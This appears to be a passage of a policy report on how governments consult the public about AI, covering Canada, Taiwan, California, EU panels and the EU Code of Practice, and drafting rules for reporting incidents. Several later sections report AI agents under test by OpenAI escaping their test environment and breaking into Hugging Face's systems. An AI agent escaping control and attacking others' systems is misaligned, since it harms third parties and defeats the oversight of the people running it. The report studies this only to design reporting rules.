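Many of the strategy's commitments are older than the sprint. Canada has had a funded national AI strategy since 2017, and it announced $2 billion for computing power in 2024. An advisory council on AI had advised ministers since 2019, and two of its co-chairs sat on the task force. Privacy reform goes back to an earlier bill, which also contained an AI law and died when the parliamentary session ended in early 2025. The strategy also relies repeatedly on money from the 2025 federal budget, including $1.75 billion to encourage venture capital. The government presented that budget on 4 November 2025, four days after the sprint closed and before the task force had reported.

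The Government of Canada also set the general direction in advance. When it announced the sprint, Solomon said the strategy would speed up the building of AI infrastructure and drive adoption across the economy. The strategy does both, and the government did not need 11,300 respondents to choose that direction.

Other parts of the strategy seem to have come from elsewhere after October, including promises to act on unsafe chatbots, the exploitation of children's data and "surveillance pricing", where a shop uses personal data to decide how much to charge each customer. None of these appears in ISED's summary. The government may have found them in individual submissions or letters, or may have been responding to the news.

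The best evidence that the consultation influenced the strategy is in small additions. Respondents suggested teaching people about AI through libraries, and the strategy names public libraries as partners. Several experts proposed trust labels for AI products, and the strategy includes a certification programme for trustworthy ones. Officials could have thought of both themselves, since libraries already teach computer skills and the government was already funding work on AI standards, but an open call can produce practical additions like these.

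A researcher could estimate how many suggestions changed a decision with the kind of before-and-after comparison that Pfeffer and his co-authors made for climate assemblies. They found that about one recommendation in ten had done so. Canada's proportion is likely to be lower, because its summary lists hundreds of loosely worded suggestions. Even a few changes might justify the cost of an online form.

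### Taiwan's online deliberation

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, wanted to know which remedies for AI-made falsehoods online the public would accept. One pressing problem was fake adverts in which famous people seemed to recommend investments. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and, from those who volunteered, chose 447 people who together resembled the population. They met online in small groups for one day in March 2024 and answered survey questions before and after their discussions.

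Participants strongly supported making online platforms check who is behind an advert and share responsibility when a scam gets through. In July 2024, less than four months later, parliament passed an anti-fraud law requiring large platforms to verify advertisers and remove scam adverts. Tang, who left the ministry that May, credits the deliberation for how quickly the law passed, and says that deepfake scams have since fallen by more than 94%.

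The dates support only part of the first claim. In 2023 Parliament had already raised the penalties for fraud using deepfakes, required platforms to take down fraudulent investment adverts on request, and made platforms that failed to do so share liability for victims' losses. The idea of holding platforms responsible was therefore at least a year old. The 447 people could add evidence that the public would back a broader version. That may have counted for a lot in 2024, because no party had a majority in the new parliament and the platforms were large foreign companies. Public backing is a plausible explanation for the speed, but so is a wave of scams that had angered voters of every party.

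Having a proposal ready also made the process faster. Officials who already know what they want to regulate can draft a bill in weeks. A deliberation that started from scratch, as Canada's questionnaire nearly did, could not have led to a law by July.

The 94% figure needs more care. News outlets were still reporting scam adverts in July 2024. The law took effect only at the end of that month, so these reports don't refute Tang, but they show that the deliberation itself had no quick effect on the scammers. Any later fall in scam adverts must have come from the law, the platforms or the police.

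A count of deepfake adverts also leaves out much of what people mean by scams. Suppose the platforms removed 94 of every 100 fake celebrity adverts, and half of the gangs behind them moved to private chat groups and fake dating profiles. Tang's figure would be accurate, but many people would still lose their savings. According to Taiwanese police, victims were still reporting losses of billions of Taiwan dollars a month one year after the law. Reported losses are an imperfect measure too, since a publicity campaign can persuade more victims to come forward. But they are closer to what the law was meant to reduce, and they have not fallen by anything like 94%.

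Taiwan remains the best case for a fast deliberation on AI. The ministry asked a narrow question, chose participants by lottery, and held the exercise when a bill was close. At a minimum, the exercise did not delay the law, and legislators knew what a cross-section of the public thought of the bill before they voted.

### Engaged California

California's state government launched Engaged California, an online platform for public discussion, in early 2025, partly following Taiwan's example. Its first subject was recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires. A statewide programme on AI opened in May 2026, and the report came out in October. The process took five months, compared with a single day in Taiwan, but the longer period gives people with jobs and children a better chance to take part.

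It is too early to say what California will decide. Governor Gavin Newsom, whose administration set up the platform, leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will inherit a report that someone else asked for. A similar handover was one reason Scotland's climate assembly struggled. California's legislators had been passing AI laws for several years before the programme opened, so a new one in 2027 would not by itself show that the programme had worked. A better sign would be a bill that includes an idea from the report that no legislator had proposed before May 2026.

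### The EU's citizens' panels

The European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, has run citizens' panels with members chosen by lottery from all the member states. In 2023 it asked a panel of about 150 people how the EU should approach "virtual worlds", the three-dimensional online spaces that companies were then promoting as the metaverse. The panel met over three weekends between February and April, one of them online, and the Commission published its strategy on virtual worlds in July, less than three months after the last session.

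The Commission replied quickly, but it had announced an initiative on virtual worlds in September 2022, before the panel met. The panel could influence the strategy's content but not whether the Commission produced one. The strategy was a policy paper with plans for guidance, skills and research, and it proposed no new law. Panel members had wanted things such as training for workers and labels for trustworthy applications, which fit easily into that kind of paper, so the overlap between their requests and the strategy is weak evidence that the panel changed anything.

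By the time the panel first met, ChatGPT had been out for about three months and public attention was moving to generative AI. The Commission had chosen the panel's subject the year before and had a schedule to keep. The panel's members gave careful answers, but their subject soon mattered much less than generative AI, which they could have discussed instead.

A newer panel of about 150 members, on how democracies can withstand threats such as disinformation, finished in November 2026 and made 23 recommendations. It is too early to judge its influence. Researchers could save the Commission's existing plans on disinformation now, so that in two years they can tell which of the 23 recommendations were already in those plans.

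### Open comments in Australia, Colombia and the United States

Most governments that consult on AI use a process closer to Canada's. They publish a paper, invite comments and close the form after some weeks. Researchers who compared such consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States in 2025 found that fewer than 1% of people took part in each country, and that officials gave little sign of having acted on the comments.

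The low turnout is the less serious of these findings. Canada's record-breaking consultation reached about 0.03% of the population, and Taiwan's 447 participants were about 0.002% of Taiwan's population. Taiwan's group was still the better guide to public opinion, because a lottery chose who could volunteer and the ministry balanced the final group.

The lack of a reply is harder to excuse, since it would take little work to fix. An authority can't answer thousands of comments individually, but it can give the fifty most common requests the kind of reasoned reply that DemocracyNext recommends for citizens' assemblies. ISED's classification system had already sorted the requests into themes, and the ministry could still publish replies beside its strategy. People who asked for strict liability or pay for artists would then at least learn why they didn't get it.

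## How long each format takes and which AI questions can wait

Canada gave the public 31 days to comment, about an eighth of the time between the start of its sprint and the finished strategy. With other formats, too, much of the time passes before and after the event. The table uses cases with known dates and separates the time taken to answer the question from the time until somebody acted on the answer.

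| Case | From question to output | From output to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge policy hackathon, 2026 | 3 days | None known |
| Attack on NIST's risk list at CAMLIS, 2024 | 2 days, but no public report by August 2025 | None known |
| Taiwan's online deliberation, 2024 | 1 day, plus recruitment | Under 4 months, to a law |
| European policy Delphi, 2024 | 9 weeks, plus 18 months to publication | None known |
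| EU citizens' panel on virtual worlds, 2023 | About 2 months | Under 3 months, to a strategy |
| Federation of American Scientists' sprint for Congress, 2024 | 3 months after the deadline for ideas | None known |
| Canada's AI sprint, 2025–26 | 4 months, to a published summary | 4 months, to a strategy |
| French climate convention, 2019–20 | About 8 months | 14 months, to a law |
| EU Code of Practice, 2024–25 | 11 months | 3 weeks, to official approval |

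The wait in the last column seems to depend less on the format than on whether someone needed the answer. Taiwan's ministry had a bill close to ready, and the European Commission had already announced its initiative on virtual worlds. The hackathon and the sprint for Congress took less time than the French convention, but nobody had promised to do anything with their proposals.

Even four months is long by the standards of AI in 2026. On 11 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By 12 September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower AI development. A consultation that opened on 1 July with questions about chatbots and followed Canada's timetable would have published its summary in early November without asking about agents that escape.

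### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The EU tried to deal with this problem by publishing drafts and revising them. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they obey the law, while those that don't sign have to show this some other way.

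The Commission called for participants on 30 July 2024. It planned to hold three rounds of online meetings by April 2025, with two weeks for written comments each time (European Commission, 2024). Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text and published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March.

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice. The experts delivered the final version on 10 July, almost ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* dates the code's adoption to 1 August. The first three drafts took between five and twelve weeks each. The last version took 17 weeks, with no public draft in between, so collecting comments from hundreds of people was not the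 slowest part.

Companies complained that the code asked too much. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google told the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. The US government sent a letter opposing the code. After the final version came out, CCIA Europe, a lobby group for large technology companies, still called its burden disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*.

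Civil society groups had nearly the opposite complaint. The developers had their own workshops with the experts, and 15 US companies made up nearly half of those invited. Everyone else attended crowded online meetings where they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance, voted on each other's questions and reacted with emojis. The groups also found that the consultants helping the Commission had business ties to model developers, and complained to the EU's Ombudsman. A Commission spokesman replied that everybody had the same opportunity to take part, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

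Giving developers extra meetings is defensible, since they know how their models work and had to be willing to sign the code. But the organisers did not hold a workshop for civil society until 24 March, after the third draft. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, thanked the experts for the workshop in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). Another participant said that by then the organisers would consider only minor changes.

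The treatment of discrimination shows why the order mattered. Google and Microsoft had argued, in identical words, that developers should not have to check their models for the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The third draft moved this risk to an optional list. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter, objected that the draft also made protections against child sexual abuse material voluntary. The sequence fits the campaigners' account of lobbying, although the experts may have found the companies' arguments convincing. However, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final text, and that developers had obtained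 important concessions.

Kroet (2025) reports that 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Mistral had earlier joined other European firms in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, which the Commission refused. Meta did not sign, citing legal uncertainty and demands that went beyond the law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 full signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. None of the best-known Chinese developers is on the list.

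The experts had wanted the code to suit the next generation of models, and the Hugging Face break-in tested this a year later. The safety chapter gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, and they can send the details later. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The text therefore covered at least one event that few people had in mind in 2025. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in.

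Nobody tested whether ten experienced drafters with two months could have written an equally durable reporting rule, so it is hard to say how much the repeated drafts helped. The revisions did let hundreds of organisations find faults before the text became official. But each extra round favoured the participants with the most staff, because a company with a full-time policy team could read every version closely, while many charities had one or two people for the whole process.

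### What goes out of date first

A list of what AI systems can do, a list of recent incidents, or a technical fix such as a particular kind of secure test environment may be out of date within months. Some questions change more slowly, such as who should pay when an AI system harms a stranger, how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit, and who may order a company to stop. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression, which began in 2020, recommended a digital services regulator and an ombudsperson's office, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. Both proposals still made sense after ChatGPT appeared, because neither depended on a particular technology.

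*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* uses a similar distinction to divide the work. It argues that assemblies are good at stating what a society values but poor at diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials have to act quickly, but an assembly could set limits on their powers beforehand and judge afterwards whether they kept to them.

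This is a sensible division, but people's values depend partly on the facts they have heard. *World Citizen Assembly about AI* includes the objection that an assembly held too early could do harm. If a world assembly in the early 1970s had called air pollution urgent and climate change a distant problem, politicians could have cited it for decades as a reason to wait. An assembly could reduce this danger by stating what would make it reconsider. For instance, it might accept that companies test agents without a licence, provided that it reviews the question if an agent breaks into a stranger's computers.

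### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, call for a citizens' assembly to help decide how fast frontier AI should advance, a question governments have not settled. AI companies say they would slow down if their rivals did, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would use a pause to get ahead. Landemore and Tang compare this to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave for a hare in case the others do.

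In a stag hunt, people cooperate once they trust each other enough. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a company, racing while others slow down is worth 3, a race by everyone is worth 2, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Let p be the company's estimate of the chance that its rivals will slow down. Slowing down is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Slowing down is better if p is above two-thirds, so the companies need a reason to believe that p is that high.

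Landemore and Tang think this requires a way to check what companies are doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to their own staff's. But the companies would choose those evaluators and define the risk limits, which is unlikely to satisfy a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

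The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 5 to the company instead of 3, racing is better whatever p is, and no witness can change that. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes the AI race that way. A government that believes the winner will dominate the world permanently probably puts a very high value on racing alone. An assembly might still influence such a government by making a race unpopular with voters, rather than through reassurance, but this would work poorly in a country without free elections.

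Landemore wrote in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a full set of national assemblies leading to a global one would be the right approach if there were a few years to spare, but that there may not be. She suggested starting with an online consultation run by AI models through services such as ChatGPT, which could produce a draft statement within months. Live online discussions would then correct the draft, and assemblies could later approve or replace it. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* responds to the concern about time by suggesting that slowing things down a little may be the purpose of deliberation.

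The fast version is also the easiest to steer. The companies whose speed is in question would own the models used to ask the questions and summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges that such models can have more extreme values than people in any country and tend to flatten moral differences, and that a summary would have limited legitimacy. In a slower assembly, somebody still has to choose the speakers, as critics of the French convention pointed out. The objection in *World Citizen Assembly about AI* includes the opposite worry, that extreme risks from AI would not come up in most countries' assemblies unless the organisers raised them.

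Independence from governments also has a drawback. Germany's climate assembly, which had no official sponsor, had far less effect than France's, which the president backed. A global assembly would need the US and Chinese governments to care about its verdict and to let a lottery choose participants from among their citizens. Landemore and Tang explain well what rivals would need in order to trust each other. But it is a guess that a citizens' assembly could supply it, because past assemblies have advised authorities on policy and have not acted as witnesses between rival powers.

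### Preparing before the question arrives

Governments can save time by having the people, the questions or the proposals ready in advance. East Belgium, a small German-speaking region, has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members have all sat on an earlier assembly. They choose subjects for new assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery, and follow what the regional parliament does with the results. Such a council could call an assembly on AI without waiting for a minister's approval, and it would already have staff, rules and a parliament obliged to reply.

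Paris created a standing assembly of 100 residents in 2021. It can draft bills for the city council, which passed the first one, on homelessness, in July 2024. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that panels chosen by lottery can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technology. Members may be quick to recall, but the Paris case suggests that even a permanent body can take years to produce its first law.

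Asking the same people the same questions again is quicker. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll used different wording, so the range is weak evidence of whether opinion changed over the year. If two separate samples of 1,000 people answer identical questions, the change between them has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Asking the same 1,000 people both times reduces the margin to 2.4 points if the correlation between their answers is 0.7. A government could recall the members of a minipublic for an evening after a major incident, tell them what had happened and ask them the same questions again.

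Proposals can also be written before there is a chance to adopt them. One of the 100 memos that the Federation of American Scientists had ready for the 2021 administration argued for a health research agency, ARPA-H. Congress first funded the agency in March 2022, and it has received more than $2.5 billion. But supporters had been lobbying for a similar agency since about 2017, so its creation can't be credited to the memo alone.

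If a memo on a fast-moving subject waits two years for a political opportunity, somebody needs to check it every few months. Each check takes a few hours if the author separated the lasting parts, such as who should receive accident reports, from details that change, such as which models count as advanced. Without those checks, a new minister could pick up a polished proposal for dealing with systems that companies no longer sell.

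### When an AI agent escapes

The Hugging Face break-in raises the question of whether developers must report it when an AI agent gets out of a test environment, and how soon. A legislature might send that question to any of these formats. California's law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027.

According to Reuters in CTech, the agent got out of OpenAI's test environment around 9 July 2026 and was inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI took several more days to realise its own agent was responsible. The two companies first discussed it around 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already announced the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

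A regulator needs to know how often agents escape and how quickly a developer can notice. Much of this is in the companies' records, so the regulator should ask for those before it asks a panel. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong. If 20,000 of those had to be reported, and each report took half an hour to read, reading them would occupy about six people for a year. For the remaining unknowns, such as how many reports a given definition of a reportable incident would produce next year, the evidence favours a Delphi panel whose members share their reasons, or a simple average of separate estimates. The panelists should be people who test AI agents or investigate break-ins, because panels have been less accurate outside their own fields.

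Some of the questions are about values, including whether a developer should warn a possible victim before it is sure, who should pay for false alarms, and when the public has a right to know. A group chosen by lottery suits these questions, and Taiwan's one-day deliberation shows that 447 people can discuss a narrow question without delaying a law. The members need to hear from a company that was attacked as well as one that was testing, but they don't need to understand how the agent got out.

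*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in and that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers the gap a mistake. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law. New York's shorter deadline will help only if the state's definition covers an escape that injures nobody and happens before the model's release.

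This part suits a small policy sprint in which people who have drafted reporting rules each write a clause alone and then compare their work. They could start from European data protection law, which requires companies to report data breaches within 72 hours and lets them send further details in stages. Staged reporting would matter here too, because OpenAI and two outside research firms did not publish their technical reports until 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

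**Stress test.** A red team could then apply the draft to what happened in July. The answer depends heavily on what starts the clock.

| The clock starts when | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves the test environment, about 9 July | About 12 July | About 24 July |
| The break-in at Hugging Face starts, 11 July | 14 July | 26 July |
| OpenAI realises its agent is responsible, by 20 July | By 23 July | By 4 August |

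A 72-hour limit from the moment of escape would have required OpenAI to send a warning during the attack, although it could hardly have done so before it noticed. If the clock started when OpenAI knew, and it found out on 18 July or later, its disclosure on 21 July would have met the deadline. Hugging Face could then have learned nothing sooner, even with the New York rule applied in full. The red team would also notice that the clock may never start for a company that doesn't monitor its agents. The drafters could require developers to monitor their tests, or start the clock when a careful developer would have noticed.

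A two-hour crisis game with the officials who would receive the report could test what happens after it arrives. The game might reveal that a report of the attack, which began on a Saturday, would sit unread until Monday, or that the regulator has no power to pass a warning to the victim.

The estimates, the public deliberation and the drafting could happen at the same time. Recruiting a group by lottery usually takes at least five weeks, so a tested clause seems possible within about three months. New York's rule will be in force by then, and legislators could compare the clause with the first reports under that rule.
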